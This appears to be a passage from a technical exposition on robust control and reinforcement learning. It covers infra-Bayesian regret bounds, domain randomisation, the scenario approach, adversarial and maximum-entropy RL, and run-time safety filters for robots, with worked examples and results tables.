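*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, includes a simple family of such hypotheses. In each state, the hypothesis recommends one action and gives a number c and a score f between 0 and 1 for every possible next state. It claims only that, after the recommended action,

expected reward + expected score of the next state ≥ c.

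The hypothesis allows every distribution that satisfies the inequality, and it allows anything after any other action. For the navigation device, a hypothesis might be that the long route takes at most 6 minutes on average. This is true and requires no theory of traffic jams or the short route. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would have to assign a probability to every travel time on both roads, and would be false if any of those probabilities were wrong.

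The agent's regret is its shortfall from the payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees. The environment may choose a different distribution from the set in every round and may react to earlier rounds. Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on this regret. The bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which families of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows like T raised to a power less than 1. Appel and Kosoy also apply the theory to linear bandits and to robust Markov decision processes with a limited number of states, but they don't address how much computing the algorithms need.

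Infra-Bayesian updating also prevents the change of plan that the maxmin thermostat made after a damp sensor reading. The agent records what each distribution would have yielded in the cases that did not occur, so on the damp evening the thermostat still ranks high heat above low heat and follows its morning plan.

In the family above, each action has its own set of distributions, so randomising cannot raise the guaranteed payoff, though it may still help the agent try actions it knows little about. The regret bounds also need at least one hypothesis on the list to be true. This is a much weaker requirement than having a complete and correct model, but the hypotheses that are easiest to satisfy guarantee the least. If the agent's best true hypothesis is that the long route takes at most 6 minutes, it has no regret at 6 minutes a day, even if a third road takes 3.

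## Training a policy over randomised simulators

Trial and error on a real robot is slow and breaks things, so engineers often train the robot's policy in a *simulator*, a program that calculates how the robot would move. The simulator is a model, and its masses, friction and delays never quite match the real ones. *Domain randomisation* trains one policy in many simulators that differ from one another. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, trace it to work by Josh Tobin and colleagues in 2017 and describe it as the dominant method in robotics for carrying policies over from simulation to reality. It has four steps:

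1. Choose which parameters to vary and a range for each, such as a mass between 0.8 and 1.2 times the measured one.
2. Draw a value for each parameter at random and run the policy in a simulator with those values.
3. Repeat with fresh draws, adjusting the policy to improve its average performance over all of them.
4. Install the finished policy in the real robot.

In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

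E_{θ∼D}[J(π, θ)],

where θ stands for the simulator's parameters, D for the distribution they come from, and J(π, θ) for how well the policy does in that simulator.

Training selects simulators at random, but the finished policy need not act randomly. The objective is an expected utility with D as the prior, so the proof that randomising never helps applies. If the policy has enough memory, some deterministic policy does at least as well on average as any random one. Memory also lets a policy work out which simulator it is in, for instance by giving a load a small push to find out how heavy it is.

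The controller u = −0.66x for the one-line reactor was already a small example of domain randomisation, since the heater's strength m was equally likely to be 1 or 2. The controller always applies the same input at a given temperature.

### The sampling distribution as a model

The controller u = −0.66x keeps the reactor stable for any m between 0.15 and 3.18, compared with 0.09 to 1.91 for the nominal design. This range extends well beyond the two values of m in the simulators. If m is 3.5, which is outside the range, each deviation is followed by one that is 21% larger and has the opposite sign. Randomising m over a narrow range adds almost no protection. If the designer draws m uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1, the upper limit rises only from 1.91 to 1.92.

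How often the simulator samples each condition matters as much as which conditions it includes. Suppose the thermostat's designer adds the open window to the simulator on only 1% of nights, but the window in the real flat is open on 30% of nights. Training still selects high heat, because open-window nights are too rare in the simulator to change the policy, although low heat is better in the real flat.

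So D is itself a model, and it can omit something or weight it badly. Averaging over D turns ambiguity about the parameters into ordinary risk, just as merging the two stages of Hansen's lottery does.

### Three ways to use an uncertain estimate

If the designer has some data from the real system, the range can come from the data. Fujinami and colleagues study this for the *linear quadratic regulator*, the full-information half of the LQG problem. The designer runs N experiments with random control inputs and fits the system's parameters by least squares. This gives an estimate and a region around it that very probably contains the true parameters. Three designs are then possible:

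- *Certainty equivalence* ignores the region and treats the estimate as exactly right.
- Robust control minimises the largest excess cost over all systems in the region, which makes it a form of minimax regret.
- Domain randomisation draws systems evenly from the region and minimises the average cost.

One of their examples has a single unknown number, the rate at which deviations grow without control. The true rate is 5% a step, but the designer's estimate is 1%, and the objective penalises control effort heavily. The certainty-equivalent controller, u = −0.0424x, would stabilise the system if the estimate were right. In the true system, deviations still grow by 0.76% a step and double about every 90 steps. The robust controller stabilises the true system for any region that contains the true value and lies between 70% shrinkage and 80% growth a step.

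Domain randomisation can also give this designer a controller that stabilises the true system, if the region is wide enough. The long-run average cost is infinite if a controller fails to stabilise even a small share of the systems drawn, so training has to find one that stabilises nearly all of them. If the region runs from 4% shrinkage to 6% growth, the best gain is about −0.082, and deviations in the true system shrink by about 3% a step. If it runs only from no growth to 2% growth, the best gain is about −0.045, and the true system is still unstable.

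With plenty of data, Fujinami and colleagues prove that certainty equivalence and domain randomisation have the same rate of improvement, which is the best that any method can achieve. The earlier lower bound for learning LQG controllers contained the ratio of sensitivity to information for one parameter. With several parameters that don't interact, the excess cost is roughly

(1/N) × (sum of the ratios)

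for these two methods, while the bound for robust control is roughly

(1/N) × (number of parameters) × (largest ratio).

If one of ten parameters has a ratio of 10 and the other nine have a ratio of 1, the first formula gives 19/N and the second 100/N. Robust control is designed for an error in the most damaging direction, although most errors will be milder. Fujinami and colleagues proved a slower bound for robust control, but they did not prove that robust control must be slower.

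With little data, the ranking of the methods changes. The bounds hold only once N is large enough, and the N they require grows with P, a measure of how hard the system is to control. It grows like the tenth power of P for certainty equivalence, but can grow like the fourth for robust control if one controller can stabilise a fairly wide neighbourhood of the true system. The proof for domain randomisation needs an even higher power than the tenth, but this seems to be a weakness of the proof. In 500 simulated repetitions on an unstable system with three state variables, domain randomisation and robust control both achieved stability with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As the data increased, domain randomisation caught up with certainty equivalence, while robust control lagged behind.

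On a simulated pendulum, domain randomisation also did better than certainty equivalence when there was little data, and equally well when there was more. Fujinami and colleagues did not test robust control there, because robust controllers are hard to compute for anything but small linear systems. Their algorithm for domain randomisation needs only gradient steps. At each step, though, it skips the sampled systems that the current controller fails to stabilise, and they have not proved that the algorithm converges.

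The proofs assume that the real system is linear and very probably lies inside the region, so they address ambiguity but not misspecification. Fujinami and colleagues remark that roboticists like domain randomisation largely because it seems to cope with misspecified models, but they leave open whether it does.

### How many simulators to draw

The *scenario approach* uses random draws to look for a worst-case design. Many robust design problems require a decision to satisfy a condition for every possible value of an uncertain parameter. There are infinitely many values, and the exact problem is often too hard to solve. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, draw N values at random and find the best decision that satisfies the condition for those N. If the problem is convex and

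N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

then with probability at least 1 − β the decision violates the condition for at most a fraction ε of all values. Here d is the number of quantities the designer chooses.

With d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 40 × (13.8 + 10), so 953 draws are enough. The finished design may then fail in up to 5% of cases (ε), with a one in a million chance (β) that the draws were so unrepresentative that it fails more often. Reducing β to 10⁻¹² raises the number of draws only to 1,506, but reducing ε to 0.01 raises it to 4,764. A sharper formula in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) reduces the original 953 draws to 772.

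The number of uncertain parameters does not appear in the formula, so a simulator with 200 of them needs no more draws than one with two. In one example, Campi and colleagues design a compensator that cancels a measured disturbance. They choose two gains and an upper limit on the output's variance, so d is 3, and with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰ they need 5,206 draws. The design keeps the variance below 1.16 for at least 99% of the plants. A compensator designed for the nominal plant gives a lower variance on that plant but a variance above 1.16 on some others.

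Neural-network training is not convex, so this formula does not cover it. More general versions replace d with a number that the designer works out after finishing the design, essentially the number of draws that the result depended on. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) extends these versions to properties that the designer did not aim for. For example, a designer who required only stability can bound the chance that the controller lacks a certain safety margin, without collecting new test data.

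The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the draws come from, because ε is measured under that distribution. Suppose the 953 draws of a heater's strength are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and the design fails above 1.45. The failure rate is 5%, which is within the guarantee. If the factory then ships a batch with strengths near 1.48, every reactor in the batch fails, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. If no event is more than three times as likely in reality as under the sampling distribution, the real failure rate is at most 15%. No such factor exists for an event that the simulators never produce, such as an open window.

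In Carè and colleagues' version, the designer does not need to know the distribution, because the draws can be measurements of the real system. Statisticians call such results distribution-free, meaning that the bound holds for any distribution, provided the distribution stays the same after the measurements end.

### Training against an adversary

When simulators are drawn evenly, much of the training time goes to ones that the policy already handles well. Adversarial training focuses on the ones it handles less well. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, a second agent learns to disturb the simulated robot to lower its reward, while the policy learns to withstand the disturbances. This is similar to the game in H-infinity design, but both players learn their strategies through training. Another method, EPOpt, draws simulators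 at random but concentrates training on those where the policy does worst.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that learned adversaries often make training unstable and protect only against a narrow set of disturbances. Their own method, RAPO, keeps a collection of simulators and gives simulator k a weight proportional to

ρ(k) e^(−βh(k)),

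where ρ(k) is its original weight and h(k) is the policy's estimated value in it. This is the exponential tilting of the multiplier rule, applied to simulators. If three equally weighted simulators have values of 10, 8 and 2, setting β = 0.1 changes their weights to 22%, 27% and 50%. A limit on relative entropy determines β, so the worst simulator cannot take over completely. RAPO also tilts the next states within each run towards bad ones.

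Kim and Sreenath tested five methods on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that carries a load on a flexible cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. Outside the training range, they used a 0.5 kg load on a 1 m cable and doubled the range of random forces. The errors below are distances from the path:

| Training method | Error inside the range | Error outside the range | Crashes outside the range |
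|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

Domain randomisation barely reduced accuracy inside the range. Outside it, domain randomisation prevented most of the crashes, but the error still nearly doubled. The adversarial method RARL did worse than domain randomisation on all three measures. RAPO did much better than either, though it is Kim and Sreenath's own method and needs more computing per training step. The errors leave out flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed most look more accurate than they were. Kim and Sreenath state that the crash rates come from 20 flights, but 20 flights alone cannot produce rates of 12% or 16%, so small differences between the rates are weak evidence.

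The pattern was similar with Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Training used masses, friction and other parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values, and testing used 0.5 to 1.5 times. Plain PPO's performance collapsed outside the training range, and domain randomisation slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Performance also fell near the edges of the training range, where parameter values were drawn as often as in the middle but the task was harder.

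### Policies that stay random

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* produces policies that keep randomising after training. It maximises

expected reward + α × entropy of the policy's choices,

where entropy is the average of log(1/π(a)) over the actions a that the policy takes. It is zero for a deterministic policy and highest when all actions are equally likely. Roboticists had noticed that such policies tolerate disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved this for two kinds of change, in the reward and in the way the environment responds to actions.

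Two actions are enough to show how the result for rewards works. Suppose the designer believes they are worth 2 and 1. An ordinary learner always takes the first. With α = 1, the maximum-entropy policy takes the first with probability e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73. Now let the true rewards be any pair r₁ and r₂ that satisfies

e^(2 − r₁) + e^(1 − r₂) ≤ 2.

The designer's values only just satisfy this. The first reward can fall by up to 0.69, but only if the second rises to compensate. For example, a fall of 0.5 in the first requires a rise of at least 1.05 in the second. Always taking the first action therefore guarantees only 1.31. The random policy guarantees 1.62, because the worst pair of rewards for it makes both actions worth 1.62. If the designer's values are correct, the random policy earns 1.73 on average, while always taking the first action earns 2.

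Eysenbach and Levine prove that, with α = 1, maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward over a set of this form. The set depends on the policy but not on the action drawn, so the worst case is fixed before the draw, just as the contents of Ellsberg's urn are fixed before the coin lands in Raiffa's bet. An opponent that could lower the reward after seeing each action would subtract 0.69 every time. The random policy would then get 1.04, less than the 1.31 from always taking the first action.

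The theorem about the environment's response has more conditions. It covers changes that do not make the usual transitions much less likely, on average over the states the policy visits, so a few states may change a lot or many states a little. The allowance for change is at least as large as the policy's entropy, so a more random policy has a larger guaranteed set. But the guarantee holds for a given positive reward only if the designer trains on a pessimistic version of it, roughly its logarithm plus a bonus for states where the outcome is naturally random, rather than on the reward itself. Eysenbach and Levine do not know whether the result extends to the relative-entropy and H-infinity sets that other robust methods use.

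In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers added an obstacle after training. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes, some of which still reached the goal. In another experiment, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Both policies succeeded at small displacements, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 to 2 cm, and both failed at larger ones. The benefit required a large α.

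It also mattered where the policy was random. In a navigation task with costly areas near the start, the maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic near those areas and varied its route later. An ordinary policy with the same amount of noise added everywhere got past a new obstacle but also entered the costly areas. An environment with a fixed obstacle is oblivious, and a policy that could see the obstacle would do better to steer around it than to try routes at random.

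Hou, Wei and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Framework For Stochastic Optimal Control Problem Under Model Uncertainty*, train an agent to prepare for the worst of a set of distributions over the unknown parameters, and add an entropy term to make it explore. In their linear-quadratic problem, the solution approaches that of classical control as the weight on entropy shrinks to zero. There the worst-case rule protects against a wrong parameter, and the randomness only helps the agent learn.

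### A safety filter at run time

A designer can also leave the policy as it is and check its actions while it runs. A *run-time safety filter* predicts the result of each action and switches to a simple backup controller if that result looks dangerous. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses such a filter with policies that choose both a control signal and how long to hold it before observing the system again. When the filter takes over, it applies a linear quadratic regulator and observes the system again after the shortest allowed interval.

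They trained policies for an inverted pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, then changed the mass by 30% without telling the policy or the filter. A second set of policies had trained with masses drawn evenly from 0.6 to 1.4 times the nominal one. The table gives the share of steps on which the filter took over:

| Test | Trained at the nominal mass | Trained over ±40% mass |
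|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 30% lighter | 30.5% | 0% |
| Pendulum, 30% heavier | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Cart and pole, 30% lighter | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| Cart and pole, 30% heavier | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor, 30% lighter | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Quadrotor, 30% heavier | 0.1% | 0.9% |

A lighter pendulum swings faster for the same torque, which caused the nominal policy's difficulties. The filter kept the pendulum stable in all 100 runs, but the average time between control updates fell from 0.40 to 0.25 seconds. A classical controller that chose its intervals from the nominal model failed on both the lighter pendulum and the lighter cart and pole. Domain randomisation removed the problem where it was serious. Elsewhere, it made little difference or slightly increased the filter's work. It shortened the pendulum's update interval at the nominal mass by only about 2%. On a more complicated quadrotor that never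 needed the filter, it shortened the interval by about 9% with no visible benefit.

These masses were all inside the range of the randomised training. Haroon and colleagues also applied outside forces, which the training had not varied. The undisturbed results in those tests match the figures for the mass-randomised policies, so the tests probably used those policies. A constant torque on the pendulum, equal to 10% of the motor's maximum, made the filter take over on 26% of steps. At 25% of the maximum, it took over on 89%, leaving the backup controller in control most of the time. Training with varied masses had not prepared the policy for a steady push, and by the same reasoning it would not prepare a policy for a neglected motor lag, which badly slowed the model-free servo controller.

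Every run in these tests finished safely, but the filter also relies on a model. It predicts one step ahead with a linear approximation at the nominal mass, and it underestimated how fast the lighter pendulum would swing. The proof behind the filter shows that the backup controller never increases a certain energy-like quantity in the linear model. It does not show that the angle stays within its limit, or that the quantity never increases for the real nonlinear pendulum. A soft penalty for dangerous actions worked less well than the filter. Policies trained with the penalty broke the safety limit on up to 35% of steps with the simpler quadrotor.
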